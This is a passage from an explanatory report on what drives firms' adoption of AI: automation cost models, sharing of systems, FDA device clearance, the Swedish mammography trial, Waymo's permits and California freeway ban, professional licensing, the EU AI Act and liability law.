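The first and last rows allow a rough estimate for the middle one. Costs that halve every year fall to a sixteenth of their 2022 level by 2026, and costs that fall by 10% a year reach about an eighth of it by 2042. Reaching half of vision pay therefore requires costs to fall to between an eighth and a sixteenth of their 2022 level. If costs fall by 20% a year, that would happen between 2031 and 2034.

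The price of computing was falling by about 22% a year when Svanberg and colleagues wrote, but computing is a small part of an AI system's cost. If engineers' pay and the price of labelled data fall more slowly, the cost of the whole system will fall at roughly their rate.

### Why partial automation is often cheapest

In the 2024 study a firm either automates a task completely or leaves it alone. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, a successor by several of the same researchers, add partial automation, in which a system does part of a task and a person does the rest. The firm chooses how accurate a system to build, and its cost is

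cost = W × [ (1 − δ) + δ × (1 − r) ] + κ

W is what the firm now pays people for the task, and δ is the part of the task that depends on sight. r is the share of the visual work that the system takes over, and κ is the cost of the system. Greater accuracy raises both r and κ, so the firm stops improving accuracy when a further gain would cost more than the labour it saves.

Li and colleagues link accuracy to labour by measuring how much uncertainty the system removes. For example, a technician sorting a scan into one of 16 equally likely categories needs four yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the possibilities. If the system narrows the choice to four categories, the technician has two questions left, and r is 50%. Psychologists have found that people's reaction time rises in proportion to this kind of uncertainty, though their experiments tested simple choices, not whole jobs.

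The cost estimates come from an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned an image model in 80 settings, varying the number of categories, the amount of data and the size of the model. They used the results to estimate how much more labour a larger investment would replace. For a task with two possible answers, such as "defective" or "sound", a small system replaces about 80% of the visual labour. Four times as much data and 100 times as much training computation raise that to 91%. With 500 categories, the same increase raises the share from 35% to 75%. A firm with an easy task gets most of the benefit from a small system and would pay heavily for further gains, so it may do best to buy the small system and keep a person for the remaining work.

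Li and colleagues took the required accuracies from a 2023 survey of 3,778 people they call domain experts. The respondents were American adults on a paid survey website who had at least two years' work experience and said they knew the occupation. They reported how often workers typically make mistakes, how often someone guessing blindfolded would, and whether anyone already records the images and results. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to estimate how many separate judgements and categories each task involves, and five researchers checked its answers.

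On these inputs, firms that build their own systems would automate 10.8% of the pay for visual work, 8.4 points through partial automation and 2.4 through full automation. Adding the option of partial automation cannot make automation less attractive, so the drop from 23% to about 11% must come from the other assumptions. The later study assumes that engineering costs are 21.5% higher, to reflect pay in 2024. It also assumes that firms retrain their systems six times a year instead of once, run 1,000 rounds of training before launch, and need a separate system for each judgement in a task. Finally, it counts only the visual part of a task as a possible saving. A truck driver who inspects a vehicle, for example, also listens to the engine, and a camera cannot replace that. Counting only the visual part is clearly an improvement, but 1,000 rounds of initial training seems a lot for a simple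 defect detector, so 11% may be too low.

### One system per firm or one for everybody

Both studies also cover the case where many employers use the same system. The table gives the share of pay for visual work that would be worth automating.

| Who uses one system | Svanberg and colleagues | Li and colleagues, full or partial | Li and colleagues, full only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single firm | 23% | 10.8% | 2.4% |
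| All firms in the economy | 88% | 99.6% | 95.8% |

If one computer vision system for each task served the whole American economy, full automation would be the cheapest choice for 95.8% of the labour compensation paid for the parts of tasks that computer vision can technically do. Even then, the automated share would be below 4% of all labour compensation in the country, so the 95.8% figure does not mean that 95.8% of workers, jobs or wages are at risk.

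The same figures weaken the case that partial automation will last. Krass's *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?* reports that Martin Fleming, one of the researchers, told a 2026 conference that partial automation is "pervasive across all of these tasks". His team's results support this for systems used by a single firm, but if systems were shared across the economy, full automation would be cheapest for tasks that account for nearly all the pay in question. Even in the study's intermediate case, in which firms in the same narrow industry share a system, people would do only about 7% of the visual work in partly automated tasks, on average. Partial automation lasts longest for tasks with many categories. Zoologists spend about 13% of their time on tasks such as identifying species, and a shared system would take over less than half of that work, whereas it would do nearly all the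 visual work of airport security screeners.

Sharing a system among firms matters more than many years of falling costs. At the prices of the time, it would have immediately raised the proportion of visual work worth automating in the 2024 study from 23% to 88%. If costs instead fell by 20% a year, that proportion would take about a decade to reach half. Sharing also doesn't require a single national supplier, since Li and colleagues find that sharing within narrow industries already makes 96.7% of the visual work worth automating. In the bakery example, a supplier with 1,000 small bakeries as customers could cover its engineers and computing by charging each about $870 a year, against savings of $14,400.

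The long-range productivity projections also depend on the share of exposed tasks assumed to be worth automating. Arnon's gain of 1.3% for today assumes a share of 23%. The gain would be 0.6% if the share were 11%, and 4.8% if it were 88%. Shares for vision tasks are only a rough guide to other tasks, but the spread is wider than most of the disagreements among economists about exposure.

### What limits sharing

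Svanberg and colleagues doubted that firms would soon share AI systems, and expected falling costs to do more to spread automation. In their simulations, substantial automation came within a decade if the market for shared systems grew by 20% a year, but took decades if it grew by 5%.

One obstacle is that the data needed to train a system may be private. In one example, a manufacturer of industrial parts wanted software to identify a broken part from a customer's photograph and send the right replacement. No outside supplier would have enough pictures of that firm's products to train such a system, let alone pictures of every manufacturer's. The firm could share its data, but the supplier might then use it to improve a service that competitors also buy. Some companies have agreed to pool data anyway, as in a self-driving project led by the chip company NVIDIA, and governments' data rules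 can make pooling easier or harder.

Tasks with the same name also differ from place to place. The government database groups X-rays and ultrasound together, but a system that finds broken bones may be useless for finding tumours. Epic's sepsis software was a shared product, and it did poorly in hospitals. Adjusting a shared system for each site brings back part of the fixed cost that sharing was supposed to spread among users.

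Suppliers must then persuade thousands of firms to buy. Svanberg and colleagues cite an estimate that as few as 20% of attempts to sell software to large companies succeed, though it comes from a sales blog and is weak evidence. The cost of selling to very small firms is also a problem. If a five-person bakery would save $14,400 a year, a supplier can't spend many hours of a salesperson's time selling to it.

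A successful supplier may end up without competitors, because high fixed costs and low running costs favour whoever has the most customers. Brookings warns that shared AI services could become natural monopolies, markets in which one supplier can serve everyone more cheaply than several. The 88% figure is based on competitive prices. A monopolist could charge bakeries just under $14,400, and they would still automate but keep almost none of the savings. If it had to charge all customers the same price, it might set one that small firms could not afford. Brookings also expects some useful systems, such as those for small health clinics, to have no commercial supplier, and suggests public support for building them.

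### Fixed tasks and general models

Both studies compare a machine with a person who does the same task in the same way. They therefore leave out the cost of reorganising the firm, any difference in taxes on labour and equipment, and the benefits of work that no employee would have done, such as inspecting goods on an extra night shift. Svanberg and colleagues tested the last omission by doubling the value of the system's work, which raised the share worth automating from 23% to only 30%. That test covers modest improvements but not the gains from designing a factory around the system.

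They also checked their approach against unemployment in American occupations between 2010 and 2020. Their measures explained 10.9% of the variation, compared with 10.7% for the best earlier score and 0.1% for Frey and Osborne's probabilities. This supports their approach only mildly, since few firms used modern computer vision for most of that decade.

A larger problem is that the 23% estimate predates general models that can do many tasks without fine-tuning. In January 2024, co-author Neil Thompson said the estimates would remain a useful guide "unless AI progress takes a dramatically different turn", according to MIT IDE's *New Research May Calm Some of the AI Job-loss Clamor* (2024). The paper gave two reasons why general models would not displace specialised ones. Much of the necessary data is private, which is still true, and progress in general models was likely to slow, which has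 not happened. A later study by Thompson, Fleming and others, which Krass describes, found that language models completed 47% to 73% of text-based tasks acceptably without edits, depending on the type of job. If the trend continues, the researchers expect the share to reach 80% to 95% by 2029.

General models are also cheap to run. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested them on the kinds of tasks that researchers pay people to do in online experiments. The two most accurate models got 82.5% right at an average cost of under 25 cents per task, and a smaller one got 78% right for three cents.

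With building and running costs this low, most of the remaining expense is human. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, propose a rule for general models, under which a firm uses AI for a task if

p + w × v < w

Here p is the price of computing for one acceptable result, including failed attempts, and w is the wage for the time a person would need to do the task unaided. The fraction v is the time a person spends checking and correcting the AI's result, divided by that unaided time.

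Suppose a clerk at the insurance office costs $30 an hour and settles a simple claim in 20 minutes, so w is $10. A model drafts the decision for 25 cents. If the clerk needs five minutes to check each draft and has to redo one claim in five, checking costs $2.50 per claim and redoing costs $2 on average, for a total of $4.75. If checking takes 15 minutes, the total is $9.75 and the office saves only 25 cents per claim. A free model would save another 25 cents in either case.

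An office still needs to process enough claims to recover the cost of connecting the model to its records. If that costs $100,000, the office recovers the money after about 19,000 claims when checks are quick, but only after 400,000 when they are slow.

*From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion for security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks. It simulated the costs and savings of using language models to analyse alerts and found most arrangements unprofitable. Under favourable assumptions about reliability, the savings from the most accurate models could support an upfront investment of about 10% of the centre's operating costs. Removing human checks raised this to between 80% and 90%, while removing the cost of redoing bad work raised it only to 20%. Sharing also mattered here, since only centres that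 bought access to an outside supplier's model could make a profit. Those that ran a model on their own hardware spent more on processors than they saved at typical volumes.

These are simulations, but firms' purchases are consistent with them. Anthropic (2025), which sells access to its Claude models, found its business customers "surprisingly price-insensitive" about the tasks they used the models for. Those customers had already decided that the models were worth paying for, so the finding shows little about firms that did not buy access. But it fits a market in which the model costs much less than the people who work with it. A firm can spend less on those people by choosing tasks whose results are quick to check, or by letting the system act unchecked where errors are rare and cost little. It has neither option if the law requires a qualified person to review every case.

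## How do safety approval and professional licences set the pace?

In some industries, a firm can't decide alone whether to use AI, however much money it would save. A hospital can buy diagnostic software only if the maker has permission to sell it, and a robotaxi company may need a permit for the roads it drives on. In most places, the law doesn't let software sign a prescription. These rules apply at different stages, from selling a product to using it.

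| Rule | What it controls | Where it delays AI | Main effect on the adoption curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product approval | Whether a supplier may sell a system for a given purpose | Between a finished product and its first sale | Later midpoint (t0) |
| Operating permission | Where and under what conditions a company may run a system | Between one place and the next | Slower growth (r) |
| Professional licence | Which acts only a qualified person may perform | Between helping that person and replacing them | Lower ceiling (K) for unattended use |

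The last column is simplified, because each rule can also speed adoption. Once a regulator has cleared a program that reads scans, thousands of hospitals can buy it without each repeating the basic tests.

### Radiologists since 2016

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten, according to Inside Story.

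Ten years after Hinton's prediction, American hospitals are still short of radiologists. Residency programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology positions in 2025, according to the economist Gans. The average American radiologist earned $571,000 that year, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*. Pay is better evidence of demand than training places, because funding and accreditation limit the number of places. Pay would probably have fallen if software had made many radiologists redundant.

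Regulation is only one of the reasons hospitals still need radiologists. Gans points out that imaging software works well where developers have plenty of clean, labelled images, which they lack for many conditions. Somebody also has to know which program to run on which scan. Demand has grown too, and people over 65 have at least twice as many scans as the rest of the population. Issue Number One (2026) reports that new algorithms need so much oversight and validation that they have done little to reduce the workload. Even without approval rules, hospitals would need radiologists for the scans that no program covers.

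### How American regulators clear AI devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats diagnostic software as a medical device, which its maker can bring to market by one of three routes. The counts below come from Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* and run to September 2026.

| Route | Type of device | What the maker must show | AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
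| 510(k) clearance | Similar to one already on the market | It is as safe and effective as the existing device, usually without a new clinical trial | 1,553 |
| De Novo | New, with low to moderate risk | The risks of this new type can be controlled | 40 |
| Premarket approval | High-risk | Clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness, often from trials | 21 |

The FDA has authorised 1,614 AI medical devices, of which 76% are for radiology. Some 96% took the 510(k) route, which compares a device with one already on the market. The first device of a new type faces the most work, but once it has passed De Novo review, rivals can cite it as the existing device in their own 510(k) applications. Yearly authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025, so the need for approval has not stopped narrow imaging products from reaching the market. However, these figures count authorised products, and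 a cleared product may have few buyers. Hospitals also consider whether anyone will pay for its use.

Clearance limits a product to specific uses. A maker with clearance for software that flags bleeding in the brain can't market it for finding fractures, so a hospital that wants both may need two products. Clearance also usually specifies a clinician as the user. One exception is IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018 to detect diabetic eye disease without a specialist interpreting the images.

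The system fits general models badly because they have no single purpose to test. According to Mesko, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI or a large language model by September 2026. The count could miss one, since it depends on what makers disclose. In a 2025 version of its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*, the FDA said it was still working on a way to identify such devices and encouraged makers to mention language models in their public summaries. A law firm can start using a new language model on the day of its release, while a company that wants to sell the same model for diagnosis has to define the use and show that the model works for it.

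### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence that AI can improve breast cancer screening comes from a Swedish trial reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

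| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, as a share of all cancers (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between screenings, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one, after screening has failed to find it. The trial mainly tested whether using AI led to many more of them. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI passed narrowly. The result does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, so ICT&health's headline, *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), is too strong. There were fewer aggressive interval cancers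 in the AI group, but Gommers and colleagues present those counts only as a description.

The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant. More sensitive screening may find slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed the patient. The trial can't rule this out, but sensitivity improved for invasive cancers and not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless.

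An interim analysis in 2023 found that AI cut the number of mammogram readings by 44%, ICT&health reports. If two readings per woman is the norm, that leaves about 1.12, so roughly one mammogram in eight still went to two radiologists. The saving depends on the Swedish standard of two readings. In the United States, usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to drop. The trial did not test software that reads mammograms without a radiologist.

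Nearly five years passed between the first woman's enrolment and the publication of the main result. At least two of those years were unavoidable, because the researchers had to wait to see which women developed cancer. Better models can't shorten that wait, and a trial's software may be several versions old by the time the trial ends.

### Epic's sepsis predictor

Epic's sepsis software shows why such slow tests can be worthwhile. It did well in the company's own tests but then missed most cases in hospitals. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers checked it against their own hospital's records and found that it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Doctors would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

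The software reached hospitals as part of Epic's record-keeping system, without FDA clearance. Requiring clearance might not have exposed the problem, though. The software used earlier antibiotic prescriptions as a clue, so a regulator who asked only for accuracy on past records could have seen the same misleadingly good results as the company. Finding the flaw required asking what information the software had when a warning would still have been useful. Monitoring after sale also matters for most devices on the FDA's list, because they came through a route that usually requires no new clinical trial.

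In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety concerns slow the spread of AI wherever errors have serious consequences. They compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods with a few hand-picked inputs, even though newer methods were available. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this largely to the difficulty of testing complex models for every situation that might arise. Another possible explanation is that complex models predict such behaviour hardly any better than simple ones, which would give agencies little reason to switch, whatever the safety rules.

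### How driverless cars get more roads

Medical clearance applies nationwide at once, whereas permission to drive can be extended by city and type of road. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, has expanded this way. It began as a Google project in 2009 and opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. By November 2026 Waymo was operating in 15 metropolitan areas.

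California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. Waymo also follows its own steps in each new city. It first drives with a specialist behind the wheel, then carries only employees with nobody in the driver's seat, then invited members of the public, and finally anyone with the app. In Dallas, the last of these steps took from February to August 2026. Freeways come later still, and Waymo described driverless tests on Dallas freeways as the final step before offering those routes to riders. In California, its cars had driven on freeways for years before public freeway rides began in November 2025 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Much of the delay therefore comes from the company's own caution, and lighter rules would not necessarily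 remove it.

Waymo's safety record is good. IIHS compared its crashes with those of human drivers in the same places from 2021 to 2024, when its cars covered about 50 million miles without a driver. Companies must report even minor crashes, while people leave about half of theirs unreported, so the researchers counted only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. On that basis, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The overall reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

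Waymo's own analysis covers more than 270 million miles to June 2026 and gives a similar result, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Waymo puts the difference at 841 crashes, which implies about 185 for its cars and about 1,026 for human drivers. The two analyses are not fully independent, since IIHS used Waymo's mileage figures, but IIHS classified the crashes itself.

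### California's freeway ban

On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on Highway 101, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. On 11 November California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the order covers both public rides and driverless testing.

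Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May over the same problem. In June it filed a recall report describing more than a dozen entries into closed work zones, and it resumed freeway service later in the year. To return after the ban, it must prove that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The DMV has not set a date for a decision.

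Waymo's low crash rate mostly describes driving on city streets, so it doesn't show that the ban was a mistake. Waymo had offered public freeway rides for only a year, in only five areas, and IIHS's data end before those rides began. Nobody was hurt in the closed zone on Highway 101, but a car that enters a closed zone at freeway speed could kill a road worker, and the first fix had not worked. Judging whether the ban saves lives would require the rate of serious crashes on freeways alone, for Waymo and for human drivers.

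The order did not affect service on city streets, and Waymo may still test on freeways with a specialist in the car. It also led Waymo to suspend freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California DMV has no authority.

### Acts reserved to licensed people

Professional licences regulate acts rather than products. American states typically allow only licensed people to prescribe drugs, practise psychotherapy or give legal advice. These rules mainly prevent firms from replacing these professionals with AI. They barely slow adoption as surveys measure it, because a lawyer who drafts contracts with a chatbot counts as a user.

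Requiring a doctor to check AI's work can add considerable cost. Suppose, as an invented example, that a doctor's time costs $150 an hour and renewing a prescription takes four minutes, or $10. If AI prepares the renewal for 25 cents and the doctor checks it in one minute, the total falls to $2.75, and the required check makes up 91% of that. Because of the check, the number of renewals also still depends on the number of doctors.

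In 2020 Utah's Supreme Court opened a "sandbox", a supervised trial in which approved companies could offer legal services otherwise reserved for lawyers and their firms. The court's office found few complaints relative to the number of services. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because clients often can't tell whether legal advice was good. Most of the companies also still had lawyers do the legal work, so the trial tested new kinds of law firm ownership more than whether software can replace lawyers.

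In January 2026 Utah went further, announcing a trial in which the company Doctronic could use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines without a doctor approving each one. The trial excluded opioids and drugs for attention disorders, and doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system could act alone. Before the launch, Doctronic reported that its AI's treatment plans had matched doctors' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, but this company figure does not show that the AI can renew prescriptions safely. A patient on a long-standing prescription may have developed a new condition that only an examination would reveal.

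Illinois took the opposite approach for therapy. Since August 2025, its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act has barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but they may not let it make treatment decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations. Each violation can cost up to $10,000. The law targets services that present themselves as therapy, so residents can still describe their depression to a general chatbot. The law may therefore keep specialised products out of the state while people turn to general ones not designed for therapy.

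Neither state's experience settles which approach is better. Utah's reviews can reveal wrong renewals, but they provide little information about patients who would otherwise have run out of medicine. Researchers evaluating the Illinois ban would have to count both harm from bad chatbots and harm to people who can't find or afford a therapist. Licensing boards receive far more complaints about treatment that went badly than about treatment that never took place.

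### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI in many industries according to how it is used. Apart from outright bans, its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. One group covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The other can include AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices, lifts and toys, which are covered by EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

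The EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to manage risks, meet data-quality standards, write technical documentation, build in automatic logs, tell users how the system works, and ensure adequate accuracy and cybersecurity, according to *High-risk AI systems* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. Suppliers must also make human oversight possible, but a person doesn't generally have to approve every decision. The Act therefore limits unattended use less than a professional licence does.

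These duties do not yet apply. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, as the table shows.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The main reason was that the technical standards were late. The law firm Cooley explains that companies would have had to demonstrate compliance without finished benchmarks. The amendments also exempt most systems that are on the market before the duties start, unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives suppliers a reason to launch before December 2027 and then avoid major improvements.

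Much industrial AI falls outside the high-risk duties. The amended Act leaves AI in machinery mainly to the EU's machinery law, and according to the regulation's preamble, a system used only for quality control unrelated to safety is not a safety component. A camera that checks furniture for scratches would normally be exempt, but software that ranks job applicants would not. Medical devices did not get the same treatment as machinery. When legislators reached their provisional deal in May, Arnold & Porter expected device makers to remain subject to both the AI Act and medical device law (*EU AI Act Omnibus*, 2026). The final text lets the European Commission limit duplicate requirements.

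### Does delay cost more lives than it saves?

Critics of such rules argue that every month of delay leaves people with a worse alternative. By Waymo's figures, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than expected over 270 million miles, or about 3.1 fewer per million miles. At that rate, a rule that postponed 100 million miles of similar driving would lead to about 310 more injury crashes. This rough estimate assumes that people would drive those miles instead and that new cities resemble the old ones. It doesn't apply to freeways, where crash rates differ. A similar argument applies to breast screening. If the Swedish results hold elsewhere, radiologists with AI would find about seven more of every 100 breast cancers at screening, a benefit that women in programmes without AI don't get.

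Both calculations use knowledge that the slow process produced. In 2021 nobody knew whether dropping the second radiologist would lead to more missed cancers, and Epic's customers had no reason to think their software was worse than the mammography system. A fair estimate of the damage done by delay would have to account for the harmful products that testing keeps off the market, and these are hard to count because most never reach patients.

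The delay argument is strongest where a rule adds waiting time but produces no information, as happened in the EU. In the preamble to its 2026 amendments, the EU conceded that late standards and unprepared national authorities had made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected". Narayanan and Kapoor, who generally favour caution, also find worries about excessive bureaucracy in European high-risk rules credible.

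Defenders of regulation reply that people will not accept AI in medicine or traffic unless somebody independent has checked it. The history of robotaxis in California is consistent with this, since the state could remove one operator without banning them all. In October 2023 the DMV suspended the permits of Cruise, Waymo's competitor owned by General Motors, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. It also accused Cruise of withholding video of the incident. General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business in December 2024, while Waymo kept its permits and expanded.

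California's strict permit rules did not prevent robotaxis from operating there. Waymo opened to the public in San Francisco two years before it began limited service in Austin, although Texas had for years required no special permit. But Waymo is based near San Francisco and had long tested there, so the comparison can't show that the permits helped. The evidence that regulation prevents some harm is much stronger than the evidence that it increases adoption by building trust. Testing whether it increases adoption in this way would require similar places with different rules, and data on how many people in each refuse to use the technology.

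Permits that expand in stages reduce the conflict between the two sides, because the public gets some of the benefit while regulators gather evidence for the next stage. They work only if regulators can see that evidence. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the federal reporting system requires companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive, and Waymo's competitors don't volunteer their mileage. Without it, a company with ten crashes could be very safe or very dangerous, and a regulator has no sound basis for letting it onto more roads.

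## How do liability, insurance, payment rules and taxes change the decision to adopt?

A hospital may buy any diagnostic program that regulators have cleared, but clearance doesn't make the purchase worthwhile. The hospital also needs to know who will pay for using the program and who will pay for its mistakes. Compared with its present way of working, a firm gains from adopting an AI system if

S + P > C + L

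S is what the system saves in wages and other running costs. P is any extra payment that customers, insurers or the government make because the firm uses the system. C is the cost of the system, and L is the change in what the firm expects to pay for errors. L is negative if the system prevents more costly errors than it causes. Taxes affect both sides, because they add to the wages a firm saves and to the price of the system.

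### A hospital's decision, one term at a time

Take software that measures fatty deposits in the heart's arteries from a CT scan. Medicare, the US federal health insurer for people over 65 and some disabled people, pays outpatient departments $950.50 for this assessment in 2026, according to ACC's *Highlights From the 2026 Hospital OPPS Final Rule* (2025). (The ACC is the American College of Cardiology.)

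The other figures are invented. The hospital uses the software on 1,000 Medicare patients a year. The supplier charges $700 per patient, and connecting and maintaining the system costs $50,000 a year, so C is $750 per patient. The software saves cardiologists time worth $40 per patient. One patient in 10,000 suffers harm for which the hospital pays $500,000, so L is $50.

| Case | Savings (S) | Payment (P) | System cost (C) | Expected liability (L) | Gain per patient |
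|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $40 | $950.50 | $750 | $50 | $190.50 |
| Savings double | $80 | $950.50 | $750 | $50 | $230.50 |
| System costs a third less | $40 | $950.50 | $500 | $50 | $440.50 |
| Liability is six times as high | $40 | $950.50 | $750 | $300 | −$59.50 |
| Medicare pays nothing extra | $40 | $0 | $750 | $50 | −$760.00 |

The payment matters most, because without it the software would have to cut the hospital's own costs by $800 per patient. A supplier that knows the hospital receives a payment of $950.50 can also raise its fee by up to $190 before the software stops being worthwhile for the hospital.

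Expected liability would have to rise almost fivefold to cancel the gain. But a hospital can't know a new system's error rate that precisely or be sure how a court would divide the blame.

### Negligence and strict product liability

A person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused harm. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test of reasonable care. By this test, a defendant should have taken a precaution if

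B < p × H

B is the cost of the precaution, p is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and H is the size of that harm. If a $20 check by a cardiologist would prevent the one-in-10,000 error in the example, it would prevent $50 of harm on average, so a hospital that skipped it would be negligent. Courts seldom have such figures, and in medical cases they mostly ask whether the doctor did what competent colleagues customarily do.

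Negligence law can also push firms towards a new technology. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Hand's court held the owner liable, even though most tug companies did not yet supply radios. If AI becomes clearly better than doctors at spotting a certain cancer, patients could make the same argument against a hospital that didn't use it, and L for adopters would turn negative.

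Under strict product liability, an injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anybody was careless. American courts developed this rule for physical goods and have not settled whether it covers software. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the Character.AI chatbot go forward, but this was an early ruling in one case.

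### The European Union treats software as a product

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, replaces rules from 1985. Software will fall under strict liability for the first time, whether it is sold alone or inside another product, according to Wolf Theiss' *Software, digital products and AI*. The law firm Covington (2025) expects more claims, partly because people will be able to recover for psychological harm and for property damage of any amount. A maker's failure to provide security updates can count as a defect, and Reed Smith notes that companies can't exclude their liability by contract.

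A patient could find it prohibitively hard to prove that a complex model was defective. The directive therefore contains presumptions in the claimant's favour, which Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* lists among its main reforms. For example, if a company withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The new rules cover only products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*.

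Only individuals can claim under the directive. If a bakery's camera system fails to detect spoiled cream and a customer falls ill, the customer can sue the system's maker as well as the bakery. The bakery can't use the directive to recover its lost sales, so any compensation depends on its contract with the supplier.

For adopters, the directive moves some expected liability from L to C. If the supplier in the hospital example took over the whole $50 and raised its fee by $50, the hospital's decision would not change. Adoption becomes more attractive if the supplier can prevent errors more cheaply than each of its customers could, which is likely for flaws in the model. It becomes less attractive if suppliers overestimate the risk or if small suppliers leave the market. A firm that substantially modifies a system can also legally become its manufacturer. That gives hospitals a reason to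 use shared software as delivered, even where adjusting it to local patients would make it safer.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Claims outside the product directive, such as a firm's financial losses or a rejected applicant's complaint of discrimination, so still depend largely on the separate laws of 27 countries. A supplier can predict its liability for a physical injury across the EU much better than its liability for a wrong credit decision.

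### Professionals who follow or override a system

When a doctor and a program disagree and the patient is harmed, a jury will see the doctor's choice differently from how it looked at the time. In "When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?" (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had received an AI system's treatment advice. The advice was either standard or unusual, the doctor either followed or rejected it, and the patient was always harmed. Participants judged doctors who followed standard advice more favourably than those who rejected it. Doctors who rejected unusual advice and gave standard care got no similar benefit.

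In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, "Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists", participants read about a radiologist who had overlooked a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI, and about 50% did when the AI had also missed the bleed. When the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had dismissed the warning, about 73% sided with the patient. That share was much lower when participants also learned how often the software raised false alarms.

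The participants were online volunteers reading short summaries, while real jurors hear experts and discuss the case. Still, the results suggest that buying the software can increase a radiologist's legal risk, since every dismissed warning leaves a record. A cautious radiologist would follow up more warnings, which adds scans and costs and weakens the human check on the software's mistakes.

Courts have so far been strict with people who rely on AI. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. The judge accepted that lawyers may use AI but held that they must make sure their filings are accurate. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$800 after the airline's website chatbot misinformed him about refunds. It rejected the airline's suggestion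 that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In both cases the organisation that used the system paid and its supplier was not a party, but neither decision settles who pays when a doctor follows a cleared device.

### Insurers' exclusions and new policies

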